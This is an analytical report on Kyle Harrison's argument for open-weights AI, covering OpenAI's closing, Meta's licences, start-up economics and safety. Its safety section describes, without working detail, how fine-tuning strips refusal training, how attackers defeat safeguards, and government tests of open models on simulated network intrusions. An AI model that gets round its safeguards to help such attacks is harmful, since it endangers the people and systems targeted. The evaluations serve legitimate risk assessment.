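# Kyle Harrison's case for open-source and open-weights AI

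## Who Kyle Harrison is and what he means by open AI

Kyle Harrison is a venture capitalist who has argued since 2023 that companies should release their AI models openly, so that others can run, study and change them, instead of selling access to models that outsiders can't examine. He thinks open release keeps the AI market competitive and stops a handful of large firms from controlling what people learn through AI. He also thinks openness makes AI safer than secrecy does. He suspects that established companies, which he calls incumbents, ask for safety regulation largely because it would hold back their competitors.

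Kyle Harrison is a general partner at Contrary, a firm that funds start-ups from their first rounds onwards and holds stakes in some of the AI companies he writes about. Before that he was a partner at the investment firms Index Ventures and Coatue, where his investments included the data companies Databricks and Snowflake. At Contrary he has backed the defence company Anduril, the payments company Ramp and the AI coding company Cursor. According to Arena Magazine's author page, *Kyle Harrison*, he founded the firm's research arm, Contrary Research, in 2022. It publishes free reports on private technology companies. Harrison also writes Investing 101, a weekly newsletter about building and investing in such companies, which had more than 17,000 subscribers when Molly O'Shea interviewed him for *Kyle Harrison, GP at Contrary on Techno Optimism, Talent Vortexes*.

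### What he has written

Harrison made most of his case in six pieces for Contrary Research. Five are columns that take a few minutes to read. The other, from July 2023, takes 53 minutes by the site's estimate and contains most of his evidence.

- April 15, 2023: in Contrary Research's *The AI Safety Debate Goes Mainstream* (2023), Harrison gives one paragraph to people who fear advanced AI and another to the optimists, and takes no side.
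- July 14, 2023: *The Openness of AI* (2023), by Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, is the fullest statement. Harrison wrote it with Andriy Mulyar and Brandon Duderstadt, the founders of Nomic, an AI start-up that Contrary funds, and with the software engineer Alex Liu. The newsletter version, Investing 101's *The Openness of AI*, has only the opening part, on OpenAI.
- October 7, 2023: Harrison (2023), in *AI Is the Cloud Wars, Continued*, took Amazon's plan to invest $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic as a sign that the gains from AI were going to entrenched technology companies more than to start-ups.
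- November 4, 2023: in Contrary Research's *From Open Internet to Closed AI* (2023), he compares AI with the internet of the 1990s. Companies that wanted to fence off the internet mostly lost, he writes, but in AI "the establishment is pulling ahead."
- August 3, 2024: in Contrary Research's *Why AI Isn't Leapfrogging Incumbents* (2024), he doubts that anyone can still build a large AI business independent of companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon.
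- February 15, 2025: Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, answers his title's question with the incumbents, a few days after US Vice President JD Vance had raised the same suspicion at a summit in Paris.

Harrison favors open models throughout these texts, which date from July 2023 on, but he grows more critical of the other side. In 2023 he and his co-authors conceded that Anthropic "likely has good intentions" about safety, and that regulation can sometimes offset concentrated power. By February 2025 he was writing of "AI safety bluster".

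Harrison's treatment of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model shook American technology shares in January 2025, also changed. In February he stressed how much value DeepSeek's models had provided by being open. Five months later, Yuan and Harrison (2025), in *AI Progress*, discussed the company in terms of chips, talent and rivalry between the United States and China, and did not mention that anyone could download R1. *AI Progress* ends with the worry that whoever has the most capable AI can use it to stay ahead. It does not address the difficulty this poses for someone who wants developers to give capable models away. In August 2025 Harrison (2025), in *Debating The Open Internet*, turned to a different kind of openness, the dispute over whether AI companies may use what publishers put on the web.

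The closest evidence of Harrison's views in 2026 is an unsigned article from Contrary Research, an outlet he founded, so the words may not be his. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large downloadable model, in July, *Kimi K3 Stuns the Tech World* called it "another recent data point in favor" of open source.

### Closed, open-weights and open-source models

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous quantities of text, until the model predicts text well. The developer also has the training data and the code for training and running the model. What an outsider can do with the model depends on how much of this the developer releases.

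| What a user can do | Closed model | Open-weights model | Open-source model, strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it (send a question, get an answer) | Yes, through the developer's product or paid interface | Yes, on the user's own machines or through any host | Yes, on the user's own machines or through any host |
| Download it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) | Only where the developer sells this as a service | Yes, within the licence | Yes, for any purpose |
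| Inspect its training data | No | Usually not | At least through a detailed description |
| Rebuild it | No | No | Roughly, given enough computing power |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed models, while R1 is open-weights. Substack's *DeepSeek unstacked* explains that anyone can download, run and tune an open-weights model. For a business, the main difference is that it has its own copy, which it can keep using if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. It can also run the model on machines with no internet connection, so that medical records, for example, never leave the hospital. It still cannot find out what data the model was trained on.

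The strict sense of "open source" comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer has to release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but must describe them.

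Harrison uses the term more loosely. In February 2025 he called Llama, Meta's family of models, "completely open-source and available to everyone." Llama fails the Initiative's test because Meta has not published the training data, and because its licence forbids certain uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier restrictions on Llama had led open-source purists to complain that Meta was twisting the term. This report calls Llama an open-weights model.

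Many others do this too. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) refers to "open-source models, or at least open-weight models". In 2023, Harrison and his co-authors also used the label loosely when they said Meta had decided to "open source" the first version of Llama, but they were more careful about its terms, adding that the licence covered only research and barred commercial products.

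This looseness matters because some of the benefits Harrison claims for openness require more than the weights. Open weights are enough for a start-up that wants to avoid depending on one supplier, or a bank that wants to keep its data in-house, because each needs a model it can download and adapt. But Harrison and his colleagues also want outsiders to be able to trace a model's biases to the text it learned from, and the people who wrote that text to get credit and payment. Neither is possible with Llama's weights alone, because both require the training data. Ideally, they want developers to "open source both data and code", which is stricter than the Initiative's own rule. Their example of a model that anyone can audit is GPT4All, Nomic's own product, a small system with public code and data that runs on an ordinary computer. So Harrison's ideal is fully open source, but the model he uses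 as his example in 2025 is only open-weights, and an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

### OpenAI's turn from open to closed

Much of Harrison's case rests on the history of OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Harrison and colleagues point out that this openness was a recruiting advantage as well as a principle. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, said the "borderline crazy" pay offers he had from large companies put him off.

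Computing power was the difficulty. OpenAI's researchers calculated in 2018 that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The company's leaders had already concluded in March 2017 that a non-profit could not raise the money to keep up. In their April 2018 charter, they still promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

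In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version as too dangerous, releasing it in stages until November. In March it set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company whose early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, about half of it as credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. By April 2023 OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, its hardware, the computing power behind it, and how the company had assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

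Harrison and colleagues think competition was the reason that mattered. Once a company has investors who expect a return, they argue, beating competitors comes before sharing research, and safety serves as "better marketing" for a decision the company would have made anyway. Their strongest evidence comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He thought releasing very powerful AI openly was a bad idea, so he might have been expected to put safety first. Yet he said in 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. There is also some support from Google, where the head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 that they could publish papers only after the work had become a product. Google didn't need outside investors, so competition was enough to make it restrict publication.

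The dates fit less well than the authors suggest. They discuss GPT-2 after Microsoft's investment and attribute it to the company's "increased access to computational resources," but by their own chronology GPT-2 came five months before Microsoft's money and a month before the capped-profit company existed. OpenAI held the model back when it had no such investors and released it in full after Microsoft invested. If capital caused the secrecy, one would expect the reverse. A defender of Harrison's reading can reply that OpenAI had been looking for money since 2017 and that a model too dangerous to publish makes a good advertisement. Britt Paris, a Rutgers University researcher whom the authors quote, suspected as much at the time. That may be right, but the same reply could be made for almost any order of events.

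GPT-3 is better evidence for their case, but they make little use of it. They call GPT-4 OpenAI's "first effectively closed model", which is true if openness means publishing research. OpenAI described GPT-3 at length in a 2020 paper, but it sold access through a paid interface and never released the weights. Judged by what users can download, OpenAI closed in 2020, within a year of Microsoft's investment.

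Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with other OpenAI researchers, reportedly after differences over OpenAI's direction since the Microsoft deal. Harrison and colleagues say Anthropic also became very secretive. They attribute this partly to the idea of "infohazards", knowledge so dangerous that its holders should not spread it, though they add, fairly, that this is a convenient thing to believe about a trade secret. If the belief contributed to Anthropic's secrecy, it may have contributed to OpenAI's too. Competition and the need for capital would then explain a large part of OpenAI's secrecy, but not all of it.

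Outside researchers lost information they needed when OpenAI released GPT-4 without technical details. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said that as a scientist she could not rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of Nomic complained that without knowing the training data, nobody could tell where the system was safe to use. That complaint applies equally to Llama. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, blamed the "pressure to monetize" for the missing details. In Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025), Falcon said that American AI would probably be further along if OpenAI had kept sharing its research, but that OpenAI "would not have been as big a company".

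OpenAI has since moved part of the way back toward openness. It released two open-weights models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. In July 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) listed it with Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft among the companies behind an open letter on open source. By then, Chinese open-weights models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Competition, which Harrison believes led OpenAI to close its models, may now be pushing it to open some of them.

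## Llama, startups and competition with the large companies

Harrison's economic argument begins with the cost of training a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to many uses. Only a few companies can afford the chips, data and researchers. If one of them publishes its model's weights, everyone else can start from a working model and pay only to adapt it. Start-ups can then sell specialised products without first raising large sums, and customers have more suppliers to choose from. Customers who dislike one host's prices can take the same model to another. This protects them from lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs too much to be worthwhile.

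Harrison and colleagues spread these steps across their 2023 essay. Citing a New York Times article, they write that training takes hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars. They quote Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, which backed the image generator Stable Diffusion. He argued that companies in health, education and finance can't use "black-box models" and will want an open one that they can combine with their own private data. The essay also cites a memo, leaked in May 2023, in which a Google engineer warned that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were "comparable in quality".

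That was far from certain in 2023. Harrison and his co-authors report that critics objected to the engineer's chart because it relied on GPT-4 to grade the open models. Jesse Mu, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that such tests covered requests like naming a restaurant and left out real knowledge work.

### Why Meta gave Llama away

Harrison's case depends on a company that will spend heavily on a model and then give it away. Harrison and colleagues thought Meta was the natural candidate because of its business model. Microsoft and Google rent out computing power through cloud businesses that the authors put at $34 billion and $26 billion. When either invests in an AI start-up, much of the money can come back as cloud revenue. Meta sold no cloud computing; it made its money from advertising and wanted models mainly for its own apps.

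Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same point to investors in early 2023. He said companies that sell cloud services try to keep their software proprietary, but for Meta it was "way better if the industry standardizes on the basic tools that we're using". Outsiders would then improve those tools, and wide use would lower their cost. He said this had already happened with Open Compute, a project for sharing data-centre hardware designs. Harrison and his co-authors add PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models that Meta released in 2016, a year after Google released TensorFlow. PyTorch overtook TensorFlow, and even OpenAI came to depend on it.

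Zuckerberg also said that openness helps with hiring, because good researchers want to share their work. This is weaker evidence that Meta would stay open, since OpenAI gave the same reason in 2015.

Meta released the first Llama on February 24, 2023, under a research-only licence, and the weights leaked on March 3. On March 13 Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The related library alpaca-lora let people fine-tune Llama on consumer hardware. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, which takes far less memory. By March 18 people were running Llama on the ordinary processor of a MacBook. Researchers at Berkeley, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon released the chatbot Vicuna at the end of the month.

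Harrison and his co-authors call Meta a champion of open source, but they also say that the leak of Llama set off the widespread experimentation. Meta hadn't authorised the leak, and nobody could lawfully build a business on the results, so the economic argument was still mostly a forecast in July 2023. Harrison and his co-authors knew this, and reported that Meta was considering a commercial release. Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, four days after they published, and all but the very largest companies could use it commercially.

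### What the cheap models cost

The essay's examples of cheap AI include Vicuna-13B, a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Its makers trained it for $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

The $300 spent on Vicuna covers only its fine-tuning. In their 2023 paper on the first Llama, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model took 135,168 GPU-hours to train (a GPU is the type of chip used for this work). Assuming a price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $200,000, almost 700 times Vicuna's bill. The largest Llama took about a million GPU-hours, or roughly $1.5 million. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. The $300 also leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on ChatGPT, whose answers served as Vicuna's training examples. OpenAI and Anthropic began to limit the use of their models' output for training other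 models.

None of this refutes Harrison's argument that one company pays and many benefit. If a hundred teams each adapt Llama for $300, they spend $30,000 in total, compared with about $20 million if each trained its own equivalent. But they save this money only as long as Meta, or someone else, keeps paying for the original model.

The essay's other figures concern the cost of running a model. Numbers Station, a start-up that built small models for companies' own data, estimated that processing a million rows with a leading model would cost at least $3,700. It claimed that its own model did the work equally well for 1/2,275 of the cost. Snorkel AI, another start-up, claimed that a legal-classification model matched GPT-3's quality while being 1,400 times smaller and costing 0.1% as much to run.

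These are vendors' claims about narrow tasks they chose themselves. I expect small specialised models to bring large savings, though perhaps smaller than the vendors claim. But the savings come from the models' size, and closed developers can sell small models too. The authors also praise small models from Nomic and from Replit, another company Contrary has invested in.

### Harrison's own doubts about start-ups

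Harrison was less hopeful about startups when he wrote alone. In October 2023 he suggested that generative AI "may not be a game for startups", and noted that the French company Mistral had raised $113 million before it had a working product. In August 2024, writing for Contrary Research, he named computing power, training data and talent as the hurdles that stop almost everyone except the incumbents.

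Harrison's evidence in 2024 was a series of unusual deals in which a large company paid to license a start-up's technology and hired its leading people. This gave the buyer most of the benefits of an acquisition, with less risk that regulators would intervene. In March 2024, Microsoft paid $650 million to license Inflection's models and hired most of its staff. Amazon then made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.AI, whose investors it bought out at 2.5 times the company's 2023 valuation of $1 billion. Harrison counted Cohere and Hugging Face among the companies growing fast on their own, but put the revenue of such firms at only $30 million to $100 million. OpenAI's revenue was an estimated $3.4 billion, but he thought it was beholden to Microsoft, whose chief executive had boasted, "We are below them, above them, around them."

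Neither column mentions open models, although by August 2024 companies had been free to build on Llama for a year. If free weights were helping startups compete with the large companies, these columns should have mentioned it.

Free weights lower some of the barriers for start-ups. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI trained their own models, and a start-up that downloads an existing model avoids most of that cost. It also needs less general training data and fewer of the rare researchers who can train a large model from scratch. But it still has to pay for computing power every time a customer asks a question, often rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and its competitors can download the same weights.

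It also depends on someone else to train the next model. The 2023 essay gives examples of how fragile that arrangement can be. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that became a non-profit, built some of the largest open models of their time with money or computing power from Stability AI, Hugging Face, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. Stability AI also paid for computing power for Stable Diffusion, and by June 2023 the press was reporting that the company had missed payroll and owed taxes.

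### Meta closes its best model, then opens it

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) noted at the launch that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products. *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that developers who had built on Llama were worried. They could keep the Llama models they had, but those would fall further behind every month.

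Meta then began selling access to a newer version, Muse Spark 1.1, through its own paid interface. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost $25 to $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and Meta charged a fraction of that. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Customers got lower prices from a closed model because a rich company wanted to take business from its rivals. Harrison's argument allows for this, but the example weakens the claim that competition needs open weights.

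Meta's reason for openness was also weakening. Bloomberg reported in July that the company was building a cloud business to sell its spare computing power, though The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) adds that the plans could still change. A week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). In 2023 he had explained Meta's openness by saying that it didn't sell cloud computing. If it starts to, it will have some of the same reasons as Microsoft and Google to keep its software proprietary.

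Meta nevertheless went back to releasing weights. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. According to Fortune (2026), he presented open models as a way to challenge Chinese developers, whose open models were getting close to the best American models. He also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta did so on October 15 (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

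The new licence has "limited commercial terms". Riley (2026) explains in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Such companies could undercut Meta's own paid interface, a business Meta didn't have in 2023. Harrison and his co-authors were right that Meta's openness follows from its business model, but Meta has since changed that model and, with it, the licence terms.

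### Who supplies open models, and who uses them

During Meta's closed months, Llama's users could turn to Chinese labs, which had become the main suppliers of strong open-weights models. In Meta's own tests, as Riley reports them, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Two other Chinese models also beat Muse Spark Open. Meta's model did better than all of them at choosing and using software tools, and on a test of office-style tasks it scored about twice as high as the other American open models. This is more competition than Harrison could point to in 2023, when so much depended on Meta, but it leaves American start-ups relying on Chinese companies whose models some politicians in Washington want to restrict.

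Cursor, the coding company that Harrison backed at Contrary, is the best example of a start-up using open weights as he hoped. In March 2026 it acknowledged that it had built its new model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor had good reason to want its own model, because it offers customers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell competing coding tools. But according to Lee Robinson of Cursor, the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's. Vicuna's makers, by contrast, adapted a Llama model for well under 1% of what that model had cost.

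Open models have also grown larger. Harrison and his co-authors expected scale to matter less, and wanted models that run on low-powered machines. GPT4All needed 4 gigabytes of memory. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the largest first-generation Llama, and Meta ran it on two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. Most businesses will rent it from a host instead. The many hosts include small specialists such as Baseten and Fireworks AI, and this choice protects businesses from lock-in. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer it on their cloud platforms, so the incumbents can earn money from open models as well as closed ones.

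Lower prices have not been enough to win most customers over to open models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), studied prices and use on the marketplace OpenRouter. Closed models cost about six times as much on average and still handled about 80% of the tokens, even though open models usually caught up with them within months. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. A price gap that wide suggests that open models were not yet putting much pressure on what closed developers could charge.

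Chinese open-weights models have since risen to the top of OpenRouter's rankings. But OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, and large companies seem to behave differently. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open models accounted for 11% of business use in late 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Harrison suggested one reason in 2024, when he wrote that "nobody gets fired for buying OpenAI's products."

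Anthropic's growth complicates both Harrison's doubt that a start-up could still become a giant and his case for open models. In October 2023 he reported that Anthropic expected to reach $200 million in revenue by the end of the year. By February 2026 its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and investors valued it at $380 billion. But it grew with closed models and billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

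### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most developers find and download open models through Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

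Harrison and his co-authors rely heavily on the public remarks of Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, and quote them at length, though he told them nothing directly. In 2023 he called concentration of power "the main risk for AI today". According to Nvidia, Delangue approached the chip company about a sale.

Nvidia's reason to keep Hugging Face open resembles Meta's in 2023. It sells chips, and the more people run their own models, the more chips they need. Nvidia says it has released more than 500 models on the site, and it has promised that the site will keep supporting every model builder and that users will not need Nvidia hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase both as a validation of open-source AI and as part of Nvidia's effort to increase its control over the software that AI developers use.

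The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, October 2026). Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing a competitor's model, for example by making models that run best on its own chips easier to find, and few users would notice. Developers could respond by moving their models elsewhere, since anyone who holds the weights can host them. The other download sites that Meta lists for Muse Spark Open belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

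## Whether open models are safer than closed ones

Many people who worry about advanced AI regard open release as a danger. Harrison and colleagues argued in 2023 that openness makes AI safer. They never set the argument out in one place, and they leave parts of it to executives whose businesses benefit from open models, but it comes to five claims:

- Outsiders can find bias and faults only in what they can inspect. The authors argue this themselves. Mark Zuckerberg said much the same in June 2023, when he credited the safety of open systems partly to the scrutiny they attract.
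- If everyone relies on one model, its failures reach everyone. This is the authors' own claim. They mention leaks of company secrets and bugs that expose users' data.
- The owner of a dominant model can censor what people learn from it, and in time influence how they speak and think. This too comes from the authors. They quote Martin Laprise, the chief scientist of Hectiq.ai, who was uneasy about people handing part of their thinking to a model shaped by "a really small group of curators".
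- Wide access lets defenders and civil society counter abuse. The authors write that openness makes "good players of all sizes" more capable. Delangue of Hugging Face told Congress that open AI gives universities, non-profits and policymakers a way to counterbalance large companies.
- Talk of AI destroying the world draws attention away from present harms. The authors quote this from Delangue, who had bias and misinformation in mind. Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, added that large companies profit from the anxiety.

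The essay also cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that progress is faster when research is open. But faster progress helps safety only if protective work speeds up more than dangerous uses do.

The authors say very little about people using open models to do harm, which has been the subject of most later debate about open models. They raise the question, then quote Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face on the need for larger tests of bias, which is a different problem. In two sentences, they answer that closed systems also give bad actors openings and that openness strengthens good actors.

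### Bias, censorship and shared flaws

The essay's examples show that different kinds of scrutiny need different kinds of access. The Washington Post and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI searched C4, a collection of 15 million websites that Google and Meta had used to train models, and found anti-Muslim bias and more than 72,000 instances of "swastika". That search required the training data, but outsiders can detect some bias in a closed model just by questioning it. Another review found a left-libertarian leaning in ChatGPT this way, although its weights and data were secret.

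The censorship argument is less well supported. The authors rely on linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that a language's structure influences how its speakers see the world, and add quotations from Wittgenstein and a comparison with Orwell. None of this is evidence about AI models, and they concede that a universal effect on people's idea of reality is "likely a ways off". A simpler version of their worry, that a few companies decide what a widely used product will discuss, doesn't depend on linguistic relativity.

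Their remedy calls for a democratic process to decide what a model may say, and for different groups to have different models. Open weights let any group fine-tune a model to its own taste, but they also make democratic control very hard to achieve, because nobody can hold the owner of a downloaded copy to a limit the public has agreed on.

Open weights free customers from depending on one company's decisions, but they may still depend on one model, which leaves a single point of failure. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many products are built on a few open models, they share those models' flaws. The company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but every business that built on an open model has to install the fix itself, and some won't. This is a notable admission because some of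 the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the open-weights GLM models.

### Is safety a pretext?

Harrison and his co-authors claim that safety is a pretext for closing models. Their main evidence is Ilya Sutskever's admission that competition was the stronger reason for closing GPT-4. But Sutskever also thought safety would become a good reason. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reports that he told The Verge OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness, and that it would at some point be easy to cause great harm with these models. Harrison's essay quotes some of these remarks but doesn't answer them.

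He explained himself best in a Stanford interview, published as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He began with the same reason for openness that Harrison gives, that it prevents a concentration of power, and called open release "a great thing" for less capable models. Then he imagined asking an AI to set up a biological research lab by itself, including doing the paperwork, paying the rent and hiring technicians. He said open release becomes irresponsible at some point on the way to that capability, though he left the exact point open to debate. Asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for this reason or because of Microsoft's money, he answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason.

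Judging by what the company's own chief scientist said, the charge is fair for GPT-4. That tells us little about later models, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits. Some of the pressure for caution now comes from people with no model to sell. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got round one model's limits on hacking tasks. Both models were closed, and the decision hurt Anthropic.

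### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that keeps its weights private has several layers of protection. It trains the model to decline harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, watches accounts for abuse and bans the worst users. If all that fails, it can change the model or withdraw it.

Of these layers, only the training comes with downloaded weights, and users can often undo it by fine-tuning. Someone who removes the refusals can then share the altered model with thousands of others. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. The developer can't see any of these changes or make users keep the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated.

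A developer can release a closed model openly later, but can't recall it after that. Before an open release, the developer therefore has to consider how people will use the model in several years, with better tools and further training, as well as what it can do on the day of release.

Tse and colleagues concede two points. They expect the danger from the largest open models to come mostly from well-resourced attackers, because those models need expensive hardware and expertise. They also omit loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction, from their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

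### Reading weights and reading code

Zuckerberg's argument about scrutiny and the essay's claim that AI is having its "Linux moment" both come from ordinary software. Linux is an operating system whose code anyone can read and correct, and this openness still works very well. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and said that Linux's core project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

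"Many eyes" find fewer faults in weights than in source code, because weights are harder to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines source code as instructions that humans can read, and weights are not readable in this way. A programmer can find and rewrite the faulty line in a program, but no line in a model makes it treat one group worse than another. That behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and even a researcher who has all of them must discover it by testing the model or painstakingly studying its internal activity.

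They do find some, and they need the weights to do it. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provide the best evidence in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They looked through about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open models, and found 258 cases in which the research needed the weights. For comparison, they also examined 137 papers that used closed models.

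They sorted the researchers' uses of models into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two others, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly required the weights because closed developers offer only limited versions of both. The last was prompting, or giving a model inputs and studying the outputs, and the researchers with closed models did almost nothing else.

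Miller and colleagues looked specifically for research that depends on open weights, so their 258 papers can't be used to estimate how much research does. Many of the papers also have little to do with safety. But examining a model's internals is central to auditing it, and outsiders can rarely do that with a closed model. Forty-nine of the papers used GPT-2, which OpenAI at first considered too dangerous to release in full.

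Most models in the sample were small enough to run on one or a few specialised chips. That weakens the argument for releasing the most capable models, since researchers get much of this benefit from small ones. Harrison could reply that some faults appear only in large models, and that outsiders should be able to look for those too.

### Marginal risk

Both sides agree that a model can help a criminal, but they disagree about how much difference its release makes. This difference is called marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or last year's free model, the new release adds almost no risk, however alarming its answers look.

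Supporters of openness think attackers already have plenty of help, including from closed models. They have a point, since the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Opponents answer that most attackers aren't skilled, that filters and bans stop many of them, and that an open model without safeguards would permanently remove that obstacle.

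*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the size of the added risk unclear. As Tse and colleagues note, Bengio and colleagues say the benefits of open weights may outweigh this risk. But Bengio and colleagues also find that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weights models, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute.

Judging each release by its marginal risk could let the total risk rise a long way over a series of releases. Every open model becomes part of what attackers already have, so the next one can pass easily if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

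### What governments found when they tested open models

The most detailed tests concern hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weights models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It tested them on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacking simulated networks from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

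AISI thinks the gap matters because it gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on one of the simulated networks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these averages:

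| Model | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 |
| Most capable US models | Closed | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

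No one was defending the network, so these results overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. The testers also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal would therefore find the closed models less useful than the table suggests, and Kimi K3 about as useful as it suggests. The comparison is also changing quickly. Kimi K3 got six steps further than a model released about a month earlier.

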